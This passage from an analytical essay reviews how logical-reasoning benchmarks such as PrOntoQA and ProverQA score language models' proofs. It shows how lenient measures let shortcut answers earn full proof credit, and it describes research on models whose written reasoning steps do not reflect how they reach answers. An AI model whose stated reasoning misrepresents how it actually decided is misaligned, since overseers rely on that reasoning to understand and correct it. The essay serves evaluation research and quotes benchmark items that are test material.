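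- *Utility.* A step is misleading if it starts from the gold proof but its conclusion lies outside it. "Fae is a mammal" is true, but it doesn't help to show that Fae is not herbivorous.

A *canonical* step is strictly valid, atomic and not misleading. Restating a rule counts as a separate step, so the two-hop Fae proof has five steps: the starting fact, then a rule and a conclusion for each hop. All five are canonical, and the proof passes every measure.

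InstructGPT's answer to the 5-hop Alex item fails. The gold proof ends at "Alex is not hot", so the correct label is False.

| What the model wrote | Classification |
|---|---|
| four hops, from "Alex is a zumpus" to "Alex is a dumpus" | canonical |
| Alex is a vumpus. | valid but misleading |
| Alex is a numpus. | valid |
| Numpuses are jompuses. | invalid, because the context has no such rule |
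| Alex is a jompus; Alex is a rompus. | invalid, because both depend on the made-up rule |
| Alex is feisty. | valid, from the starting fact |
| True | wrong label |

The checker marks only "Alex is a vumpus" as misleading, because that is the step where the model departed from the gold proof. The proof is wrong because "Alex is not hot" never appears. If the model had ended the same text with "False", it would have received full credit for its label but still none for its proof.

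### Four measures of proof accuracy

A proof counts as correct if some path of acceptable steps leads from the premises to the conclusion, even if the proof has errors elsewhere. Under *strict* proof accuracy, only canonical steps are acceptable. *Skip* accuracy adds strictly valid steps that leave something out, *broad* accuracy adds broadly valid steps, and *valid* accuracy adds both.

| Proof that Fae is not herbivorous | Strict | Skip | Broad | Valid |
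|---|---|---|---|---|
| every rule and conclusion written out | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "Cats are carnivores" left out | no | yes | no | yes |
| first combines two rules into "Every cat is not herbivorous" | no | yes | yes | yes |
| only the last sentence, "Fae is not herbivorous" | no | yes | no | yes |
| made-up rules, then the correct last sentence | no | yes | no | yes |

The skip results in the last three rows follow from the published pseudocode, which tests each sentence against the whole context. The context always entails the gold conclusion, so a model that writes this conclusion passes both the skip and valid measures, regardless of what it wrote before. A model that found the right polarity by lookup could therefore get full credit for a proof.

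Strict accuracy closes this gap but also fails sensible proofs that leave out a rule. To detect shortcuts, a tester can instead require every intermediate conclusion but not every rule. For example, a proof would have to state "Fae is a carnivore" but could omit "cats are carnivores."

### What InstructGPT's proofs contained

On 5-hop items with invented nouns, 93.2% of text-davinci-002's steps were strictly valid, 2.4% were broadly valid and 5.9% were invalid. At least one of these figures must be slightly off, because they add up to 101.5% and Saparov and He also give 93.2% as the share of canonical steps. Even so, the model seldom made an invalid step.

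A model that gets 93.2% of proof steps right can still fail to finish most proofs correctly. A 5-hop proof has eleven steps, and if each step were independently correct at that rate, only 46% of proofs would be free of errors.

Saparov and He also identified the first non-canonical step in each failed proof. For the largest model, this was most often a valid but misleading step, such as "Alex is a vumpus". For smaller models, it was more likely to be an invalid step or one that skipped part of the reasoning. The largest model sometimes returned to the gold proof, but it became less likely to do so the longer it had departed from it. Its main weakness was choosing between rules that both applied.

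The Alex proof is also slight evidence against lookup, because it ends with "Alex is feisty". A model that took its answer from a sentence about "hot" would probably have ended its proof with a statement about "hot".

### Why matching scores don't vindicate the label

Saparov and He compared label accuracy with each proof measure across 48 experiments. Label accuracy correlated poorly with strict and broad accuracy and better with skip and valid accuracy. They concluded that label accuracy is a good measure of reasoning.

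However, they made this comparison with the opposing distractor in place. They report no proof scores for the version without it, where InstructGPT's labels were almost perfect. If proof accuracy on the hardest 5-hop items had stayed at 54.5% while label accuracy rose to 99%, label accuracy would have overstated the model's reasoning by 44.5 points. The 48 experiments can't show whether this happened, so they support using label accuracy only on items where the distractor blocks simple lookup.

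Label and proof scores also agree partly because of how the lenient measures work. These measures accept any proof that contains the correct last sentence, and a model can get the label by comparing that sentence with the query. The two scores would then agree even if the model had found the sentence by a shortcut.

Average label accuracy can also correlate with average proof accuracy when some correct answers lack a proof. Suppose a model proves a share *r* of the items and guesses the rest. Its label accuracy is (1 + *r*)/2, which correlates perfectly with *r*. At *r* = 0.55, it gets 77.5% of the labels right, but 29% of those right labels are guesses. A tester should count how many right labels come with a valid proof, separately for each hop count.

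### Newer models on one to three hops

McGinness and Baumgartner (2025), in *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, tested three leading models from each of December 2023, September 2024 and June 2025. They generated 300 PrOntoQA items, 100 each at one, two and three hops, with false ontologies and distractors. Their six prompts ranged from the question alone to instructions to reason forwards from the facts ("bottom up") or backwards from the query ("top down").

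A response is *complete* if it contains every fact and rule in the gold proof. It is *faithful* to a strategy if those statements appear in the order the strategy requires, even if other text comes between them. The percentages of complete and faithful responses are calculated only from responses with the right label.

| Model | Prompt | Right labels | Complete, among right labels |
|---|---|---|---|
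| GPT-4 (2023) | bare question | 83% | 1% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | reason step by step | 75% | 91.7% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | bare question | 93.3% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | bare question | 94.3% | 99% |
| o3 (2025) | bare question | 96.7% | 99.3% |
| o3 (2025) | reason step by step | 90.7% | 100% |
| o3 (2025) | one worked example | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | bare question | 98.7% | 100% |
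| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | bottom up | 100% | 100% |

When given only the question, GPT-4 usually answered just "True" or "False". It was right 83% of the time, but the study doesn't show whether it deduced the answers internally or used a cue. Asking it to reason step by step lowered its label accuracy by 8 points, though most of its right answers then included the necessary steps. Judged by label accuracy alone, this instruction would look purely harmful.

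GPT-4 also often reached the right answer without following the requested order. With the top-down prompt, it got 98.7% of the labels right, but only 45.7% of those responses followed the strategy.

Completeness is a weaker standard than validity, because neither check tests whether one sentence follows from another or penalizes extra invalid sentences. The bottom-up prompt also tells the model to list the rules and facts, which makes completeness easier to achieve. The label scoring was lenient too, because the researchers rechecked only the answers first marked wrong, which could raise a score but not lower it.

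*Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls* (McGinness and Baumgartner, 2025), a related study of the 2023 and 2024 models, found weak to medium positive correlations between complete reasoning and right answers in the 2024 models. Those models made few errors when they followed the prompted strategies, so there were few wrong answers to compare with the right ones.

### What saturation at three hops shows

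The best 2025 models could answer questions that needed three rules, even when the rules contradicted real-world facts and the context contained irrelevant sentences. Their written responses nearly always included the necessary steps. The near-perfect label scores that Canoğlu and Qara reported in 2026 are consistent with this.

Three hops was never a hard test of depth, though, since text-davinci-002 already handled 3-hop items quite well in 2022. Near-perfect scores also make it hard to rank models, and some come from small samples. o3's perfect score with the bottom-up prompt is based on only 123 responses, so it is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2.4%.

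To check for contamination, McGinness and Baumgartner replaced the names and concepts in the generator with new ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 99.3% and 100% on the new items, so it hadn't merely memorised the old ones. But the new items kept the same sentence patterns, including any surface cues. The paper also reports two different scores for the bare question with the old names, 89.7% in this check and 98.7% in the main results, and doesn't explain the difference.

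The sample item in the paper still has such a cue. It asks whether Alex is luminous, and the context contains "Each snake is luminous" and "Every dog is not luminous". "Snake" or "snakes" appears in four sentences and "dog" in only one, so the recurrence rule gives the right answer. The best models' complete written reasoning makes it less likely that they relied on this rule, but their label scores can't rule it out.

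Longer items can still be hard for small models. Huang and colleagues tested Qwen3-1.7B on their extended version of PrOntoQA after several kinds of training. It scored between 52.0% and 57.1%, little better than guessing. This result provides almost no evidence about frontier models, but it shows that saturation at three hops doesn't extend to every length and model.

### Similar answers with very different proofs

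More recent work checks the steps with a logic solver. In *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) make the model write each step in a fixed format that gives its conclusion, the earlier statements it depends on and the rule of inference. The solver then checks whether those statements contradict the negation of the conclusion. If they do, the conclusion follows.

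A second check tests whether the named rule of inference permits the step. When a conclusion fails a check, later steps can't use it to pass that check.

The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B with and without rewards for verified steps, then tested both versions on the hard questions in ProverQA.

| Training | Right answers | Steps that follow | Steps that also pass the rule check |
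|---|---|---|---|
| without verification | 90.3% | 82.5% | 57.7% |
| with verification | 92.6% | 93.6% | 90.2% |

Answer accuracy differs by about 2 points, but the share of steps that follow logically differs by 11. The gap on the rule check is more than 32 points, but some of those failures may be sound inferences that name the wrong rule. The 11-point gap is therefore the better estimate of how much the logic differs.

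Answer accuracy can even rise while the reasoning steps get worse. After ordinary fine-tuning on ProverQA, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on ProofWriter rose from 80.9% to 82.2%, while the share of its steps that followed logically fell from 77.1% to 64.7%. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) describes a ProofWriter item on which GPT-3.5-Turbo reached the right conclusion, although two of its steps had no support and another contradicted the premises.

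Zhang and colleagues also trace the proof backwards from the answer to find which steps support it. Anyone testing a model on PrOntoQA could do the same to ignore valid but irrelevant sentences, which the model might write just by restating the context.

### Proofs written after the answer

A valid proof with every hop written out is good evidence that a model can produce the deduction, but it doesn't show that the model used the deduction to choose its answer. The model could find "not opaque" by lookup, choose True, and then work out the steps from Fae to that conclusion.

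In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) trained small networks from scratch on arithmetic problems of the form *a* × *b* ± *c*. Each problem is followed by a written step *d* ± *c* and an answer, with every result reduced to its remainder after division by 97. They then replaced *d* with a random number. A model that uses its written step should base its answer on the new number, while one that ignores the step should still answer the original problem.

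The models used their written steps when the steps in the training data contained few errors. Above a certain error rate, the models increasingly ignored their steps and worked from the original problem. In one run, a model used its steps early in training, then became uncertain when a step and the problem disagreed, and finally ignored the step. Further training on flawed reasoning can therefore make a model's written steps a worse guide to how it gets its answers.

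Another experiment added shortcuts. The problems had the form (*a* ± *b*) × *c*, with a written step *d* × *c*, and used remainders after division by 38. A problem counted as having a shortcut if *c* was 0, 2 or 19. When *c* is 0, for example, the answer is 0 whatever *d* is. Wang and colleagues concluded that the models skipped the written step more often on problems with shortcuts.

That conclusion is plausible, but the test doesn't support it well. If *c* is 0, changing *d* leaves the correct answer at 0, so a model that always uses its written step will seem to ignore the change. The same happens half the time when *c* is 19 and about 5% of the time when *c* is 2. Averaged over the three values, such a model would keep the same answer 52% of the time. The paper also describes one result as moving in the opposite direction from what its conclusion requires. The experiments with errors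 in the training steps are much better evidence that a model can write a step and then ignore it.

A similar test could work on PrOntoQA items with a false branch. Suppose the real chain proves that Fae is a tumpus and is not opaque, while the false branch says that yumpuses are opaque. The tester stops the model after "Fae is a tumpus", changes "tumpus" to "yumpus" and lets it continue. If the model now concludes that Fae is opaque, its answer depends on the written step. If it still says that Fae is not opaque, it may have chosen the answer earlier, or it may have noticed and corrected the false statement.

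### When the checker can't read the proof

Saparov and He's parser accepts only sentences that fit the generator's grammar and marks everything else as incorrect. Their eight worked examples made the model more likely to write in that style, but a model that answers more freely may express a valid step in words the parser doesn't recognise. Strict parsing can therefore lower proof accuracy and make a model that reasons well appear to use a shortcut.

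McGinness and Baumgartner avoided this parser by writing 118 search patterns and reviewing 835 responses by hand. This work makes the scoring fairer but is hard to repeat whenever a new model phrases its responses differently.

Solvers have a similar problem when someone has to translate ordinary sentences into logic. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) points out that a step can fail even if the inference is fine, because its writer didn't cite a necessary premise or because the translation doesn't match the sentence. A tester should therefore report unreadable proofs separately and check a sample of the failures by hand. A fixed format avoids much of the translation problem, but the score then also depends on how well the model follows it.

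Tests that allow only an answer, including most tests of latent reasoning, provide no written proof to score. The tester has to rely instead on removing cues from the questions and on altering the questions or the model's hidden states.
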